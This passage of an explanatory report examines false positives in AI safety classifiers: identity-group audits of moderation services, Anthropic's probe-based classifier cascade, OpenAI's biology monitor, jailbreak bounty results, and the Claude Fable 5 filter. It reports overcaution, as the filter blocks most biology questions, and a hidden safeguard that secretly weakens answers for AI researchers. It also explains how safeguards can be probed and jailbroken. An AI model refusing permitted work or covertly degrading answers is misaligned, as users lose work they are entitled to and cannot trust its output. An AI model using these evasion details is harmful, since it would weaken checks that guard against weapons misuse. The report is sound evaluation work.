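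| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Female | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latinx | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslim | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

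Four of the five services did best or nearly best on texts about women. The rest of the ranking depends heavily on the dataset. OpenAI's result for LGBTQIA+ people was its lowest on Civil Comments, at 72%, and its highest on HateXplain, at 95%. One dataset is therefore not enough to show that a service protects a particular group badly. Some samples were also small, such as the 202 ToxiGen texts about women.

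Most of the false positive rates the researchers report are for Google. Its rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for some groups. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google flagged 385.

Part of the explanation may be that Google's service also scores ordinary subjects, such as health, finance, and religion and belief. Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset, and their appendix lists health and religion among Google's categories. If those scores counted, a neutral sentence about Judaism or disability could be flagged just for its subject. The researchers were also puzzled that exchanging "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, which would fit this explanation because both words concern religion. However, they report that the false positive rate was high in each of the several configurations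 they tried.

### Whether services flag text about some groups more often

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false positives. They were interested in people who use AI to write stories, and asked whose stories a filter would block. For services that return flags, their measure is

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about a group ÷ false positive rate for all texts.

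A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. For services that return only scores, the researchers compared median scores on harmless texts instead.

The audit covered Perspective, Google's Natural Language API, OpenAI's service, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt published by Anthropic. The prompted Claude model is a different system from the classifiers Anthropic runs on its own traffic. The test data included 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments and tweets, and 23,722 texts closer to what people write with generative AI, mostly film plots and summaries of television episodes.

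The researchers labeled plots by age rating, counting a plot as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or had an equivalent television rating. This saved them from paying people to label thousands of texts. They identified which groups a text was about using lists of terms in some datasets, and Wikipedia categories and IMDB tags for films and shows. When they checked the term lists against human judgments, the lists were right at least 93% of the time for every group.

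The table shows the group with the highest suppression value for each service.

| Service | Short comments | Plots and other AI-related text |
|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

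The groups most affected weren't always minorities. Texts about non-Christian religions were affected most consistently, with higher scores or more wrongful flags in all six of the researchers' statistical models, which controlled for text length and slurs. Texts about straight people and Christians were often treated as well as other texts, or better.

A large ratio can go with a fairly low error rate. OpenAI's overall false positive rate was about 20% on the comments and 3% on the plots and similar text. Its ratio of 5.05 for men therefore means that it wrongly flagged about 15% of those texts, while its ratio of 2.19 for non-Christian comments means that it wrongly flagged about 44%. A user would probably care more about the 44% error rate, although its ratio is less than half as large.

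The paper gives Claude an overall false positive rate of 60% on comments. This rate and the ratio of 1.97 for comments about white people can't both be correct for the same texts, because Claude would then have flagged more than 100% of the harmless comments about white people. The figures for plots are consistent, with Claude wrongly flagging about 8% overall and 25% of those about men.

The categories behind the wrongful flags often matched stereotypes. Services were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about sexual orientation (straight as well as LGBT) for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Google's classifier also gave disability texts high scores for health and non-Christian texts high scores for religion. These scores correctly identify the topic, so anyone who treats them as signs of harm will create false positives that aren't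 the classifier's errors.

A plot about men may also contain more fighting than a plot about a wedding. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the group because of such differences. Short phrases in which only the group's name changes give better evidence. On these, OpenAI's suppression value was zero for most groups but 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. OpenAI had trained an earlier classifier on templates of this kind, as described above. The training seems to have worked for several groups on sentences like the templates, but much less well on ordinary comments, where non-Christian texts still had a value of 2.19.

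Perspective had the lowest worst-case value on plots and the second lowest on comments. Proebsting and colleagues link this to Jigsaw's years of work on the problem, which suggests that other companies could reduce the bias too. But Perspective's ratios come from median scores, and a service can have similar medians for two groups and still score more of one group's texts above the threshold.

### Dialects, other languages and images

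Hartmann and colleagues classed about 7% of Amazon's and OpenAI's false positives as dialect, such as African American English, compared with 1% of Google's. As with counter-speech, these shares don't show how often a service flags the dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) measured that rate for an automated toxicity model and found more false positives for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. A company using the model could reduce wrongful flags by raising its threshold, but the gap between the dialects would remain.

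The evidence on other languages is weaker. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier built for Singapore, covering English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, outperformed several commercial and open systems on 17 benchmarks. The Singapore government uses the classifier. Local training data probably helps, but the team works for the government's technology agency and was testing its own product. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) has the same weakness, since it compares a vendor's own model with OpenAI's omni-moderation and systems from Mistral AI and Anthropic. It notes that OpenAI's model had not been specifically tested on or adapted to Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco.

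Studies can also introduce errors by using the wrong output from a service. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on comments from German newspapers, treated any flag from OpenAI's service as hate speech, although the service then had eleven categories, including self-harm and sexual content. A comment describing a suicide attempt could therefore count as a false positive for hate, even if the service had correctly flagged it for self-harm and given it a low score for hate.

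In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt an academic classifier that checks TikTok clips for content unsuitable for children. The rebuilt version wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips whose language the software couldn't identify and 4 of 46 harmless English clips. The gap is 8 percentage points, but with only 12 clips in one group it could easily be chance. The test set contained 790 clips, but only the harmless ones in each group count towards that group's false positive rate.

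They found firmer evidence at an earlier stage, where the system cut the speech and on-screen text in a clip to the first 64 word pieces. Vietnamese text splits into pieces differently from English, so this limit removed more of a Vietnamese clip before the text reached the classifier. Hosted services can have similar limits. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and its documentation didn't mention this, according to the later review by Hartmann and colleagues. An auditor who sends long texts without knowing the limit may blame the classifier for missing content it never received.

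Subasi and Chudziak say that fairness audits of moderation have so far covered only text. Their study audits video moderation, but not a commercial service. The image filters of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft therefore still lack an audit comparable to those of the text services.

### Disagreement over labels and thresholds

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems without needing a correct label for every text: OpenAI's and Mistral AI's moderation services, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test set was 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. Most combined "all" or "some", a group's name and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call for exclusion or harm. The rest were neutral or positive.

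The systems often disagreed about identical sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Mistral AI's service was the most likely to classify text as hate speech. Mistral's service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the overall meaning. Either approach is defensible. A school might want to block every slur, but doing so on a support forum would block many people who use a slur they have reclaimed.

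The services agreed more on race, gender and sexual orientation than on education, class and interests. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different policies. OpenAI, for example, counts abuse of unprotected groups as harassment, not hate. The comparison shows that a user's treatment depends on which service a company has chosen, but it can't show which service is right.

The two larger audits depend on labels that both teams found reasons to question. When Hartmann and colleagues read the errors, they disagreed with the dataset's label on 10% of OpenAI's apparent false positives and 12% of its apparent misses, and were unsure about another 13% and 18%, respectively. The two readers agreed well beyond chance, but far from perfectly.

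The labels matter even more in the study by Proebsting and colleagues. Of 50 comments they read that OpenAI's service had apparently flagged by mistake, 23 contained biased speech against a named group. In the collection of plots and other AI-related text, 29 of 50 items counted as wrongly flagged involved violence, such as shootings in television episodes. OpenAI's violence category covers depictions of death and injury, so many of those flags may have been correct under its own rules, though they would still be a nuisance to a screenwriter. The study measures how far the services depart from what film ratings allow, which is a reasonable standard for fiction but not the one the companies applied.

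Thresholds also affect the results. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUC there was 83%, so it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues saw the same pattern in other results and concluded that thresholds were probably responsible for some of the errors. They found that only Jigsaw gave customers real guidance on choosing a threshold. Google told its customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

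Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's unpublished thresholds by sending many texts and seeing which scores come with a flag. Proebsting and colleagues estimated each category's threshold this way and used the thresholds to put OpenAI's scores on a common scale. The method is useful to auditors, but they would need to repeat it after every update.

Changing the threshold can't help when a classifier measures the wrong thing. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on political incivility in tweets by members of Congress, in which no threshold brought its F1 above 0.33. Perspective was built to detect rude comments that might drive people out of a discussion, but political incivility can take other forms.

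### What outsiders can't measure

Black-box audits are good for controlled comparisons. Researchers can send the same text to five services, or change one word and compare the results, and the companies don't select the examples. The audits show that these classifiers react to the names of groups and overlook indirect hate, but not how often these errors affect real users.

One obstacle for auditors is that the share of correct flags depends on how common hateful content is. On Civil Comments, where half of the texts were hateful, about 81% of OpenAI's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only about 4% would be correct on a site where 1% of comments were hateful. An auditor would need a sample of the site's traffic to find the actual figure.

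*FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that uses public data on real moderation decisions, from an EU database, to compare how often platforms automate those decisions in different languages. A higher share of automated decisions in one language may be a reason to look for errors there, but the comparison doesn't show whether any decision was wrong.

Many companies sample their own traffic. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that platforms usually estimate precision by having experts review a random sample of decisions, and that hardly anyone checks the result. They propose comparing a platform's operational records with its published target, but the work is theoretical and untested on real data.

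Outsiders also can't tell when a service changes. Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, and got consistent results. This suggests the services were fairly stable over those months, but Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw didn't disclose a model version. OpenAI has retired its old text models and Perspective is about to close, so the error rates for both will soon be mainly of historical interest. Omni-moderation may have quite different error rates.

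A classifier's error rates can change even when the classifier stays the same. *HateBench* (2025) reports that hate speech detectors have more trouble with hate speech written by newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. A service that performed well on text from 2023 may therefore miss more hate speech today.

Neither of the two large audits includes a reply from the companies. A useful reply would state which version the researchers tested, whether they used the right categories and thresholds, and whether a later model makes the same errors. Proebsting and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone who can pay for the queries can test a later model for the same errors.

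## Classifiers for weapons-related requests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI also run classifiers on their own models that look for a much narrower range of content than the services in the earlier sections. Anthropic's classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's cover biological and chemical threats and cyberattacks. Missing a dangerous request could lead to enormous harm, which is a reason to set low thresholds. But many of the people who ask about viruses and toxins are scientists, students and doctors, and false positives harm them most.

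### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers, is named after its "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define what is allowed. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not.

The rules for chemical weapons restrict help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most dangerous agents. The much longer list of permitted content includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school experiments, and even very basic information about chemical weapons. It also includes requests for a fake ID, which are harmful but outside this classifier's scope.

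In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category, then harmless and harmful answers to them. A second model removed any refusals. The team varied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by imitating known attacks. They also added harmless questions from contractors to reduce false positives.

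Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, which is faster than OpenAI's 2022 method, which relied on people labeling real traffic. However, synthetic questions may differ from what people actually ask. Markov and colleagues found that real traffic improved their classifier far more than synthetic text did.

The original system had two classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that checked the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

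Stopping an answer partway helps only if the classifier acts early enough. In a test on 10,000 answers to simulated attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 answers (about 1.2% of the total) already contained harmful information when it cut them off. Those 117 would appear as successes in a log that recorded only blocks.

### Refusals in the first two versions

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately prioritized resistance to attacks, and they acknowledged that the refusal rate was impractical. They then expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. With the same rules about weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

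The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from a third system, which used the improved method but covered only chemical weapons. Claude's refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points when the classifiers were on, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic says that the rise was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could produce a difference of this size in such a sample. The classifiers may still have blocked some people. If Claude by itself refused 1% of conversations (an invented figure), and the two refusal rates are treated as independent, the true rise could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

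The figure also depends on the classifiers' thresholds, which the researchers chose to catch the most attacks while staying within limits on false positives. One limit was a 0.5-point rise on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The rise of just under half a point on Claude.ai is therefore roughly what they aimed for. The effect was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

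### A cheap probe and a costlier second check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, a cascade built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

The cheap classifier is a probe of the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

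z = w · a + b, score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model would take about 8 billion.

Suppose a student asks how the anthrax vaccine works. The system handles the exchange in four steps:

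1. The probe computes z for each token and keeps a running average, so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, nothing more happens. If it rises above the threshold, perhaps because of "anthrax", the system escalates the exchange.
3. A larger classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the question and the answer together and produces its own z. An answer such as "yes, the second one" means nothing without the question.
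4. The system combines the two as 0.55 × the probe's z + 0.45 × the classifier's z, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

If the probe gave the student's question a z of 1 and the classifier gave it −4 (both invented), the combined z would be −1.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the student would get an answer.

The system can tolerate frequent false positives from the probe because the probe only escalates queries to a second stage and doesn't block them. During a month of testing, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million queries, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated queries. If the probe had acted alone at the same threshold, it would have refused all 55,000. In the cascade, most of its false positives only add some computing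 time.

The probe's misses are more serious because exchanges it doesn't escalate never reach the larger classifier. If, hypothetically, the probe escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier caught 95% of those, the system would catch only about 90%. The probe's threshold for escalation therefore has to be low.

Training the probe was complicated because each label applied to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it as it unfolds. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same polite paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position t by

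e^(z_t ÷ τ) ÷ the sum of e^(z_s ÷ τ) over all positions s,

with τ set to 1. A position where z is 1 then counts about 150 times as much as one where it is −4. The probe can rate the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal.

The mistakes of the probe and the larger classifier also tended to overlap less than those of two separate language models, so combining their results helps. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a compute overhead of roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

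### What the 0.05% figure counts

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier runs on live traffic and records what it would have done but doesn't act. This lets a company test a filter on real requests without inconveniencing users, but because the classifier blocks nothing, the company gets no user reports of wrongful blocks.

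Cunningham and colleagues call the result a flag rate, which is the right term. Anthropic's summary of the research calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. To calculate that, somebody would have to establish which of the queries were harmless. The two rates are related by

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate,

where π is again the share of queries that are harmful. The table shows what a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million queries, would mean if the system caught 90% of harmful queries (an invented recall).

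| Harmful queries per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |

The flag rate is close to the false positive rate only if the harmful queries that the system catches are far rarer than 5 in 10,000. This is plausible because few people ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. If so, nearly all the queries the classifier would stop are harmless. Anthropic could check this by having experts read a few hundred flagged exchanges, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report such a review.

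The false positive rate can't be meaningfully higher than 0.05% on average, but it could be much higher for some users. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and every flagged query was among them, 5% of those queries would be flagged. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. Claude Fable 5's biology filter, the subject of the next section, affected scientists in particular.

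Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals per conversation under rules that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged under rules that covered all four types of weapon. If each conversation had ten queries and the flags were spread evenly, flagging 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations.

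Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they also measured three of their own earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

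By this measure, the final design refuses about a third less often than the oldest system, not 87% less often, and more often than either of the other two. Even this comparison is approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things. The final design's clearest advantage is its lower cost, which is given relative to the first system.

### How Anthropic estimates misses

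Nobody knows how many harmful requests get past these classifiers in ordinary use. Anthropic estimates the risk by red-teaming, in which it invites people to attack the system and pays those who succeed.

The attackers try to get answers to a fixed set of questions about weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the questions. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and one answer is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a 50-step process, in which someone using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step and about an 8% chance of completing all 50. With the classifiers, those chances fall to 77% and about 0.0002%. The researchers stress that this is only an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, and real people can ask again after a failure.

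In the test of the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports of successful attacks, but no report showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is only limited evidence of how a usable product would perform.

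A public trial in February 2025 went less well. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic would have reported no successes if the trial had ended on the fifth day, so a lack of successful attacks partly reflects how long people have been trying.

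For the 2026 systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk success if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk successes | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
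| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by a language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system had the lowest rate of successful attacks, with one in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours, but one success is too few to establish that it is the strongest. If it were only as good as the earlier cascade, about 1.7 successes would be expected, so one would be an ordinary result. If it were no better than the oldest system, 3.7 would be expected, but the chance of one or none would still be about 12%. The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic made the system much cheaper to run without weakening it, but not that it made the system stronger.

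These rates aren't false negative rates either, because each attempt is a message from someone who is experimenting, and most experiments fail. Measuring a false negative rate would require a set of harmful requests typical of real attackers and a count of how many got through. Payment also affects who takes part. The researchers report that no attack on the earlier cascade in the bounty program matched an unguarded model on all the questions, but that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort.

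Some failures come from the software around the classifier. In the prototype test, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would not have found this error.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar cascade. A fast classifier first flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. That model classifies the answer under OpenAI's list of threats, if any apply, and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

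OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic, while Anthropic's probe checks for harm. A question about the anthrax vaccine should always reach OpenAI's second stage, because it concerns biology. Checking for the topic makes the first stage less likely to miss a dangerous question, but it also sends many harmless biology questions to the reasoning model.

OpenAI also uses activation classifiers in higher-risk cases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced them in July. When one fires, the answer pauses while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it isn't, the answer resumes, so a false positive at this stage causes only a short delay.

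OpenAI built a deliberately difficult test set to measure the monitor's performance. It includes borderline cases derived from live traffic, conversations that the company's investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior that OpenAI hasn't seen in live traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The test can help find weaknesses, but it can't show what share of flags are correct in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the proportion of harmful examples.

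In the July card, OpenAI reported "an early 93.5% recall" for its biology safeguards, meaning they missed about one test prompt in 15. Red-teamers wrote these prompts, which OpenAI calls key prompts, while attempting six tasks that stand in for developing new biological threats. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, the precision or the false positive rate, so the recall figure is hard to interpret.

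The September card gives more informative results from an outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (its recall) and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.7%. If one biology request in 100 were harmful (an invented share), about 15% of the refusals would be correct.

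These rates cover the whole system, because SecureBio counted both blocks by the monitor and answers in which Astra itself avoided the question. When OpenAI tested the model without the monitor, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The two tests used different questions, so subtracting 2.2% from 4.7% would not give the monitor's share.

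OpenAI compares SecureBio's results for Astra with those for Sol, which refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 99% of the harmless ones. Astra's miss rate was about half of Sol's, and its rate of wrongful refusals was almost five times as high. But OpenAI's biology filters were off when SecureBio tested Sol, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). If they were on for Astra, part of both differences would be due to the filters rather than the new model.

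### What a blocked user can do

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers that a block means their request matched patterns associated with weapons. It acknowledges false positives and lists causes such as long, complicated instructions and the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of code. A programmer whose request had nothing to do with biology could therefore be blocked by a filter meant to stop weapons makers, and would be unlikely to guess why.

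The probe's score wouldn't explain much either, because it is a weighted sum of a huge number of activations, none of which corresponds to a rule. OpenAI's reasoning model at least assigns an answer to a part of the threat list, which could serve as a reason code if the company shared it with the user.

Anthropic advises developers to retry a blocked request on the older Claude Sonnet 4, which has different safety measures, and to contact support if they think the block was wrong. OpenAI offered a similar retry on weaker models in ChatGPT when it tightened its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6. A weaker model may be good enough for a question about vaccines but less suitable for research that needs the best model available.

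Both companies also give vetted users wider access. OpenAI's biology program is open to organizations that pass checks on the institution and its intended use. It still blocks the most dangerous help. A student or an independent researcher would presumably have to apply through an institution. For everyone else, OpenAI's monitor restricts help with some legitimate laboratory work, including troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses. Blocking such a request can be correct under OpenAI's policy even if a vaccine researcher makes it, so the block wouldn't be counted as a false positive.

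## Claude Fable 5 and a filter that was set too wide

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology. A student who asked what mitochondria do got the answer from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had set the filter this wide on purpose and spent the following months narrowing it.

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). According to Anthropic's launch post, when a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

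Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because the new models could do much more real scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they did better than specialized protein models even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same skill.

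A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocking nearly all of biology let people in other fields use the model in the meantime, but it was worse for anyone with a biology question.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. This flag rate is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how unevenly the blocks were distributed among them.

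The filter also stopped work that only mentioned biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that researchers use to measure gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 on launch day to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The classifier immediately flagged the request, and the software offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Opus models had already helped Patro's lab convert several other programs, so the fallback still had some use. But Patro wanted to find out whether Fable 5 was better, and the block prevented that.

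Some blocks had no obvious connection to any of the filtered subjects. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported customer complaints the day after the launch.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had another safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered these requests, but the system deliberately made the answers worse without telling the user.

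Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the methods listed in the card. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors alter the model's behavior by shifting the numbers it computes internally. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's weights. With any of these, the user would see only a weaker answer.

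Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. Those requests came disproportionately from AI researchers, who reacted angrily. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

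Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic had argued in the system card that the restriction avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

Anthropic defended the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes, learning something about where the boundary lies from each block. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, which in practice means blocking more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release it sooner, with "very few false positives".

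This argument is reasonable about the number of errors, but it leaves out how much harm each one does. A user who sees a block can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but a researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend days on bad code or abandon a good idea. To use invented numbers, if a hidden safeguard wrongly affected 100 requests and a visible one 1,000, the hidden one would do less harm only if each of its errors was less than ten times as bad as each visible error.

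Hiding the safeguard also makes it harder to show that false positives are rare. Anthropic's staff could have reviewed flagged requests, but users couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. API customers would also receive a reason. The company warned that users might get more false positives as it refined the classifiers, a drawback that follows from its own argument. Anthropic kept the restriction on AI development, which Willison would have preferred it to drop entirely.

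### What 120 exam questions showed

In June, a pseudonymous author tested how often Fable 5 blocked harmless academic questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 15 from each of eight subjects. A script sent each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

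The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the author's counts.

| Subject | Blocked | Rate | Range consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78–100% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
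| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27–79% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |

The filter blocked a question about what happens to a population of giraffes when a change in the environment favors the tallest. It also blocked an ordinary physical chemistry question about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a three-component mixture.

The author reports an overall false positive rate of 36%, or 43 blocks in 120 questions, but that rate depends on the mix of subjects tested. The filter blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%) in biology, chemistry and medicine combined, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Adding 120 mathematics questions that all passed would have lowered the overall rate to 18% with no change in the filter.

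In live traffic, the share of blocked questions depends on what people ask about. If a hypothetical 2% of questions concerned biology, chemistry or medicine, a 71% block rate on those would stop about 1.4% of all questions. The 36% figure therefore doesn't conflict with Anthropic's report that the safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Someone deciding whether to use the model for biology tutoring would learn more from the rate for each subject than from either figure.

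Fifteen questions are enough to show that something was badly wrong with the biology filter, but not to measure most of the block rates precisely. The true rate for college medicine could have been as low as about a quarter or as high as four fifths. Fable 5 also blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the filter presumably targets. If the two subjects had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

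The author took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample and tested one configuration at one point in time. Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the author warns that the rates may soon be out of date.

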